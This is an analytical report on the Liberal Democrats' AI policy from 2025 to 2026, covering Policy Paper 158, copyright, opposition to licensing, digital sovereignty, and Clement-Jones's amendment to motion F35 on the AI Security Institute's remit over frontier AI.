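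People would gain a right to an explanation when AI produced an outcome with significant consequences for their welfare, and a right to appeal. The scope of the right to appeal is not entirely clear, because one passage applies it to any decision made by an AI and another to decisions "wholly or predominantly" made by one. If an employer's software ranked 500 job applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten, a rejected applicant could appeal under the second version only if the ranking counted as the main part of the decision.

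The working group also promised to maintain existing rights under data protection law. Parliament passed the government's data bill a few months later. If Clement-Jones was right that the bill weakened people's protection from automated decisions, the party would now have to restore some of these rights to keep this promise.

The Liberal Democrats wanted a Digital Bill of Rights to make the rights in the Council of Europe's AI convention enforceable. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the UK signed its convention in September 2024. Clement-Jones has since pressed ministers to ratify it. Ratification would bind the UK internationally, but Parliament would normally also have to pass a law before individuals could enforce the convention in UK courts. The party's plan therefore went further than his questions in the Lords, and would probably matter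 more to someone treated unfairly by an AI system.

#### Copyright

The working group rejected the idea that developers should be able to train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. It argued that opting out takes technical knowledge that most individuals and small organisations lack, and that owners cannot easily check whether a developer has respected their choice. It proposed to "examine requirements" for developers to record their training material. Independent auditors would check the records and tell owners whether a model's training data included their work, and the new regulator could impose sanctions.

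Auditing differs slightly from the solution peers voted for in 2025, which relied on developers disclosing information. An auditor can inspect records without publishing them, so developers could keep some trade secrets. But copyright owners would have to trust the auditor, and somebody would need to pay for the audits.

The party also wanted a new legal right to one's own image, voice and personality, which would protect people from AI impersonation even after death. The usual exceptions for parody and fair use would still apply.

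#### International agreement

The party's long-term aim was an international agreement on governing AI. The working group admitted that this might seem impossible, but pointed out that the US and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear materials during the Cold War. The precedent shows that rivals can agree when both see a danger. It is less helpful as a guide to enforcement, because inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, while anybody with a copy of an AI model can make another.

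As a first step, the party again proposed joining the Trade and Technology Council. In the same paper, the working group warned that Donald Trump's election could significantly undermine international agreement on regulating new technology, but it did not say what the UK should do if the US lost interest in the council.

### The conference vote and his part in it

Conference passed the motion endorsing the paper in spring 2025, with three amendments. Collins proposed it, and Jonathan Everett, who had chaired the working group, made the closing speech. The Liberal Democrats' *Science, Innovation and Technology* shows that the printed agenda had accidentally left out the motion's section on AI strategy, including the regulator. The conference organisers had to put it back with a drafting amendment.

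In a written question published in the Liberal Democrats' *Conference Extra* (2025), party member Abrial Jerram asked whether the motion and paper were "very vague" and, if so, whether that was deliberate. The missing section probably contributed to that impression, but the complaint also has some merit against the paper, which does not define its thresholds or cost its regulator.

Clement-Jones made the closing speech for Amendment One, on AI and copyright, which Manuela Perteghella MP had proposed. It criticised the government's copyright consultation as confused and called for record-keeping, independent audits and proper payment for creators. Most of these demands were already in the paper, partly in identical wording. The amendment made the party's position firmer by committing the party to introduce record-keeping duties, which one passage of the paper had only promised to examine.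 The Liberal Democrats' *Conference Report Spring 2025* (2025) confirms that the amendment passed. Amendment Two called on the government to adopt the principles of an AI declaration that the UK had refused to sign in Paris, and Amendment Three opposed government access to encrypted data.

This speech is the best evidence of Clement-Jones promoting a particular AI policy inside his party. He gave it between the Lords' first vote on AI and copyright in January 2025 and the larger votes in May, and he was making much the same case at conference as in Parliament. His part in writing the paper is harder to judge, and no particular passage can safely be attributed to him. He was one of 21 members of the working group, along with Collins and the former MP Julian Huppert, and the paper has a note that membership does not mean agreement with every proposal.

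### Inspection without licences

In the 2025 policy paper, the party's working group opposed "moves to licence AI", meaning rules that would require official permission to develop or use it. The group accepted that licensing seemed attractive for security, but argued that "limiting who can access new technology does not make it safer". It was more worried about a few large companies with closed models taking decisions in California that ought to be open to democratic oversight in the UK. It therefore wanted an open-source unit in government and a fund for businesses developing open-source software. Clement-Jones made a similar case for open models in the Lords that September.

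The HFEA is an odd model for a regulator that would not issue licences, because licensing is central to the HFEA's work. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a clinic needs a licence to create embryos outside the body, and the HFEA can suspend or withdraw the licence if inspectors find serious problems. The working group praised the HFEA's inspections and enforcement but did not mention the licences on which both largely depend.

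A regulator can inspect and punish companies without licensing them. A business does not need a licence to handle personal data, yet the data protection regulator can investigate and fine it. Health and safety inspectors can stop dangerous work at a factory that never needed their permission to open. An AI regulator could work the same way, especially if developers of high-risk systems had to register so that it knew whom to inspect.

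Open models make this much harder. If inspectors find a dangerous fault in a closed model, they can order the company to fix it or switch it off. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. The regulator would have to act before release, and could do so through the paper's binding standards on testing. Requiring a model to pass before release would amount to licensing, but letting developers release it without passing would offer little protection where mistakes are hardest to undo.

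Licensing would also put the burden on developers to show that a system is safe enough. This might be useful in cases like the one Clement-Jones cites, in which Anthropic released models in 2026 despite weaknesses the AI Security Institute had found. A licensing authority could have held the models back until the company fixed the problems.

There are good arguments against licensing. Large companies can afford lawyers and lengthy tests more easily than a start-up or a university team, so licences could strengthen the firms whose power the party wants to limit. Independent researchers can study an open model more thoroughly than a closed one and may find faults that its developer missed. A British licence would also do little to stop people downloading models published abroad.

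These objections are much stronger against licensing all AI than against licensing only the most powerful systems, which few start-ups could afford to build. The working group was willing to set special rules for large or high-risk developers in the Lovelace Code, and it could have considered doing the same with licences. The threshold for requiring a licence would need regular revision as powerful models became cheaper to make. Without such licences, the party's support for open models is compatible with effective enforcement for most ordinary AI, but not for the most dangerous models.

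The conference motion does not mention licensing, but it endorsed the whole of Policy Paper 158, so the paper's opposition to licensing became party policy. In January 2026, Clement-Jones told the Lords about ControlAI's campaign to license advanced AI, a measure the paper had rejected.

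## The 2026 AI paper and the conference vote on frontier AI

After conference approved Policy Paper 158, Clement-Jones and Victoria Collins worked on a second AI paper, *A Liberal Vision for AI*. They issued it in their own names as a spokesperson paper, so it did not become party policy on publication. In September 2026 conference debated a motion on the same themes and passed an amendment on frontier AI that Clement-Jones had proposed.

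### Everyday AI and the spokesperson paper

The two spokespeople ran a project called Everyday AI to gather ideas for the party's policy. Social Liberal Forum's *Getting the Tech Revolution Right* (2026) describes a lunch before the spring 2026 conference where Collins previewed the results. She wanted to back British innovation, give people more power over technology and get the infrastructure right. She also warned that older people and women from ethnic minority backgrounds were less likely to use AI and could lose out as it spread through work and public services.

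Collins and Clement-Jones also held several months of roundtables and meetings with more than 100 stakeholders. The sign-up page for their paper, *A Liberal Vision for AI*, names four of them: Anthropic, Google, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of data and AI) and the Molly Rose Foundation (a charity concerned with young people's safety online). The page does not include their recommendations. It summarises the paper as a call for the government to back British technology, supported by a "people strategy", an infrastructure plan and a digital sovereignty strategy.

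On 20 May 2026, Collins told the Commons that she and her "technology counterpart in the Lords" had published the paper, then asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan replied that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI action plan, but did not mention a bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

There is more detail in Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* (2026), a press release of 22 April that lists "key proposals from the AI policy paper". This probably means the spokesperson paper, since the AI GCSE on the list was not in the education chapter of Policy Paper 158. The proposals were:

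- AI literacy in the National Curriculum, a GCSE in AI (an exam that pupils usually take at 16) and a £10,000 training grant for every adult.
- An opt-in licensing system for creative work, so that AI companies would need consent and have to pay, plus new rights against deepfakes.
- A single AI regulator to enforce a statutory code of ethics, with compulsory testing for safety and bias.
- A National Online Crime Agency to tackle AI scams, voice cloning and identity theft.

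The training grant is worth the same as the "Skills Wallet" of 2019, and the regulator follows from the 2025 policy. But the position on copyright is firmer than in Policy Paper 158, which rejected an opt-out system without clearly requiring developers to get permission first.

### The digital sovereignty plan

The press release was mainly about digital sovereignty. Collins complained that the UK had become "a digital colony of Silicon Valley", and the party warned that Donald Trump could shut off technology that public services depend on. The party put the government's active contracts with large US technology firms at nearly £8 billion. It also objected to Palantir, an American data company with more than £183 million of government contracts, handling NHS data.

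The £8 billion is not a very good measure of the danger, because about two-thirds of it goes to Accenture and DXC, which mainly sell IT services and consultancy. Losing them would be disruptive, but a department could hire other people to run its systems. Cloud services are a bigger risk because the provider can switch them off immediately.

Two months later, the warning looked more credible. A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from everyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer thought the US had acted because of security flaws, and the minister pointed out that Americans had lost access too. Even so, a decision in Washington had cut British users off from an important technology almost at once.

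The party's remedy was to use public contracts to build up British suppliers, especially for critical services. It promised them billions of pounds of work while respecting the UK's international procurement obligations, which limit how far a government can favour domestic firms. It planned to get round these limits by giving more weight to "social value", the wider benefits of a contract, such as local jobs. This might not be enough, because an American company that builds a data centre in Wales and hires local people could score well on social value while leaving the UK just as dependent on it.

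In a Lords exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Safety* (2026), Clement-Jones noted that Narayan had admitted that government procurement was too hard for British start-ups. He asked when ministers would reform G-Cloud, the framework through which public bodies buy cloud services, and suggested that "sovereign AI" would otherwise remain a slogan.

Critics of digital sovereignty argue that complete independence is unrealistic and that countries should rely more on international collaboration and open technologies (House of Lords Library, 2026). The Liberal Democrat plan mostly avoids this objection because it concentrates on critical functions. Its more obvious gap is collaboration with Europe. After an all-party group meeting that Clement-Jones chaired, Christian de Vartavan argued in Lib Dem Voice's *Time for the UK to engage with Europe on AI sovereignty* that the UK should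 work with European countries that have the same aim, and recommended studying Poland's language model, PLLuM. The party did not include this in its conference motion, which is odd for such a pro-European party.

### Motion F35

Conference debated *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, motion F35, in Brighton on 22 September 2026. The committee that sets the agenda chose 20 of the 61 policy motions it received, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Reports to Conference* (2026). The Liberal Democrats' *Conference Agenda* (2026) allotted 40 minutes to F35, including seven for Collins, who proposed it, and four for the mover of each amendment.

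Twelve members submitted the motion, F35. Conference did not vote on the spokesperson paper, so the paper's new proposals became policy only if they were also in F35. The motion did not include the AI GCSE, the online crime agency or opt-in copyright licensing, and it replaced the £10,000 grant with an "AI training guarantee for adults" with no sum attached.

The motion's requests to the government follow the three ideas that Collins had previewed in the spring:

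| Aim | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Back British innovation | Review the limit on a tax-relief scheme for investors in start-ups; trial a 30% "social value" requirement in digital contracts; let start-ups test AI services with councils; develop a computing strategy based on chip design and low-power AI |
| Help people use and trust AI | Teach AI skills in schools; guarantee training for adults; widen the AI Security Institute's scope; uphold the Council of Europe's AI convention |
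| Share the benefits of infrastructure | Adopt a digital sovereignty strategy; require data centres to provide local jobs and put their waste heat to use; bring gigabit broadband to every home and business |

Conference also reaffirmed older pledges, including raising research and development spending to 3.5% of GDP. A separate amendment from the Lambeth branch committed the party to keeping data centre development consistent with net zero emissions by 2050. In January, Clement-Jones had asked ministers for a sustainability plan, but he did not move this amendment.

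The evidence does not fully support one statistic in F35. Ministers had told Collins that 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their digital estate on the cloud, and that everyone surveyed used one of two leading American providers. F35 states that 55% of organisations host more than 60% of their estate with those two companies. Some may also use other providers, so the true figure could be lower.

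### Clement-Jones's Amendment One

Clement-Jones's Amendment One changed what the party wanted from the AI Security Institute. In paragraph 5.9.4 of Policy Paper 158, the party had welcomed the Institute but complained that its remit "doesn't go far enough". The draft of F35 repeated the paper's proposal on ethics almost word for word. The amendment replaced the wording on ethics with wording on frontier AI.

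| Text | What the Institute should cover |
|---|---|
| Policy Paper 158, paragraph 5.9.4 | Ethics as well as safety, so that AI systems use data responsibly and do not entrench inequalities |
| F35 as drafted | Ethical considerations, for the same two reasons |
| F35 as passed | Frontier AI with capabilities that create a material risk of harm to national security, of catastrophe, or of significant harm to individuals or groups, including through "unsafe or rights-infringing outcomes" |

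The final version changed the subject from whether AI systems in general treat people fairly to how much damage the most powerful ones could do. If a bank used a simple program that wrongly rejected loan applicants from poorer areas, the draft would have given the Institute a reason to examine it, but the final version would not, because the program is not frontier AI.

The phrase "rights-infringing outcomes" keeps some of the concern about ethics. If employers screened job applicants with a frontier model that discriminated against disabled people, that could count as significant harm to a group. But the clause covers systems whose capabilities create a risk, and bias is usually a flaw rather than a capability, so a minister who wanted a narrow remit could exclude discrimination. The text no longer mentions responsible use of data, although a serious breach of privacy might still count as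 infringing people's rights.

Conference passed the amendment. The Liberal Democrats published the result without a vote count or the speeches, so it is unclear how Clement-Jones argued for the change or whether anyone opposed it. People who submit amendments must explain their intended effect, but the party did not publish that explanation.

He most likely made the change because the draft did not mention frontier AI. He had spent much of the year warning the Lords about it, and a major party motion on AI would have looked out of date without it. He may also have thought that the lead regulator proposed in 2025 should handle ethics. That would be a sensible division of work, since the Institute's main skill is testing advanced models. But he could have added frontier AI and kept the wording on ethics. Deleting that wording left F35 with very little on unfairness from ordinary AI systems,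 which currently affects many more people.

#### What "widening" could mean

The final version still calls for "widening the scope" of the Institute to include frontier AI, which is confusing because the Institute was already testing frontier models. Clement-Jones knew this, and on 25 February he told the Lords that it had been "established primarily with a focus on frontier AI safety risks" and asked whether it could also assess wider risks to the labour market (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2026). "Widening" made sense in the draft, which would have added ethics to the Institute's work, but the amendment did not remove the word.

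It can still mean something, but less than it seems to. The Institute already works on national security and catastrophic risks, so naming them adds little. Significant harm to individuals goes further, since it could cover damage to mental health, which Clement-Jones included in his broad definition of safety in January. The government has also used a broad definition, interpreting AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate" (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*).

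Widening the Institute's scope would not give it stronger powers. Even if ministers accepted the whole clause, a developer could still refuse to let the Institute test a model, or release one that the Institute considered dangerous. In the Lords exchange on 16 June about Mythos and Fable, the minister had faced a call for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches, but conference did not include one in F35.

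### No AI bill and no regulator

F35 does not call for an AI bill or an AI regulator either. In spring 2025 the Liberal Democrats had voted for a "robust regulatory environment" with powers of inspection and enforcement, and Policy Paper 158 promised legislation. The party still listed a single regulator among its proposals in April 2026. Olney, another Liberal Democrat, had urged Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, to introduce a bill because companies were creating AI they did not understand, in *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. F35 notes that 71% of UK businesses see unclear rules as a barrier to adopting AI, which would have supported a call for clearer rules.

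F35 left out the regulator, but it did not repeal the earlier policy or contradict it. The motion mainly lists requests to the current government, while the regulator was part of what the Liberal Democrats would do in power. That may explain why they left out the regulator, but it does not really explain why they left out the bill, since Labour had promised one and Collins had asked about it only four months earlier.

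The omission is particularly awkward for Clement-Jones, who had been asking ministers for binding legislation since January. His amendment was much milder than his speeches. He could have tried to add a call for legislation to F35. The copyright amendment he supported at conference in 2025 had inserted several new clauses, so he was not limited to replacing a few words. Perhaps he wanted a short change that was likely to pass, or thought the 2025 policy was enough.

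F35 does not mention superintelligence. Stan reported the parliamentary letter supporting a ban only a week before the vote, after the 7 September deadline for conference amendments.

On international rules, the motion is closer to what he had said in Parliament. Conference called for "enforceable multilateral standards", and on 23 June he had asked whether the UK should champion binding international obligations. But conference wanted the UK to "uphold" the Council of Europe convention, while he had asked about ratifying it. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd answers that the convention created no new human rights obligations and allowed countries to implement it through "sector-led regulation". If she is right, ministers could ratify it and keep point-of-use regulation, so ratification would be a poor substitute for an AI bill.

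### The party's line in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Liberal Democrats' approved position on AI is F35 plus the parts of Policy Paper 158 that F35 did not change. The party wants legislation, a lead regulator with binding standards, an AI Security Institute that covers serious harms from frontier AI, and less dependence on foreign suppliers for critical public services. It still opposes licensing AI, and conference has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence. The party's programme of policy papers up to spring 2029 does not include another on AI, although the last slot is still open and members can submit motions before then.

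The party may need one sooner. In the letter Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, the Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, according to the transcript Byrne published. F35 has no policy on this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has two Liberal Democrats among its 11 members, had already identified a lack of controls on how companies train models and use them internally. Amendment One is broad enough for the Institute to study these systems before release, but companies could still refuse it access.
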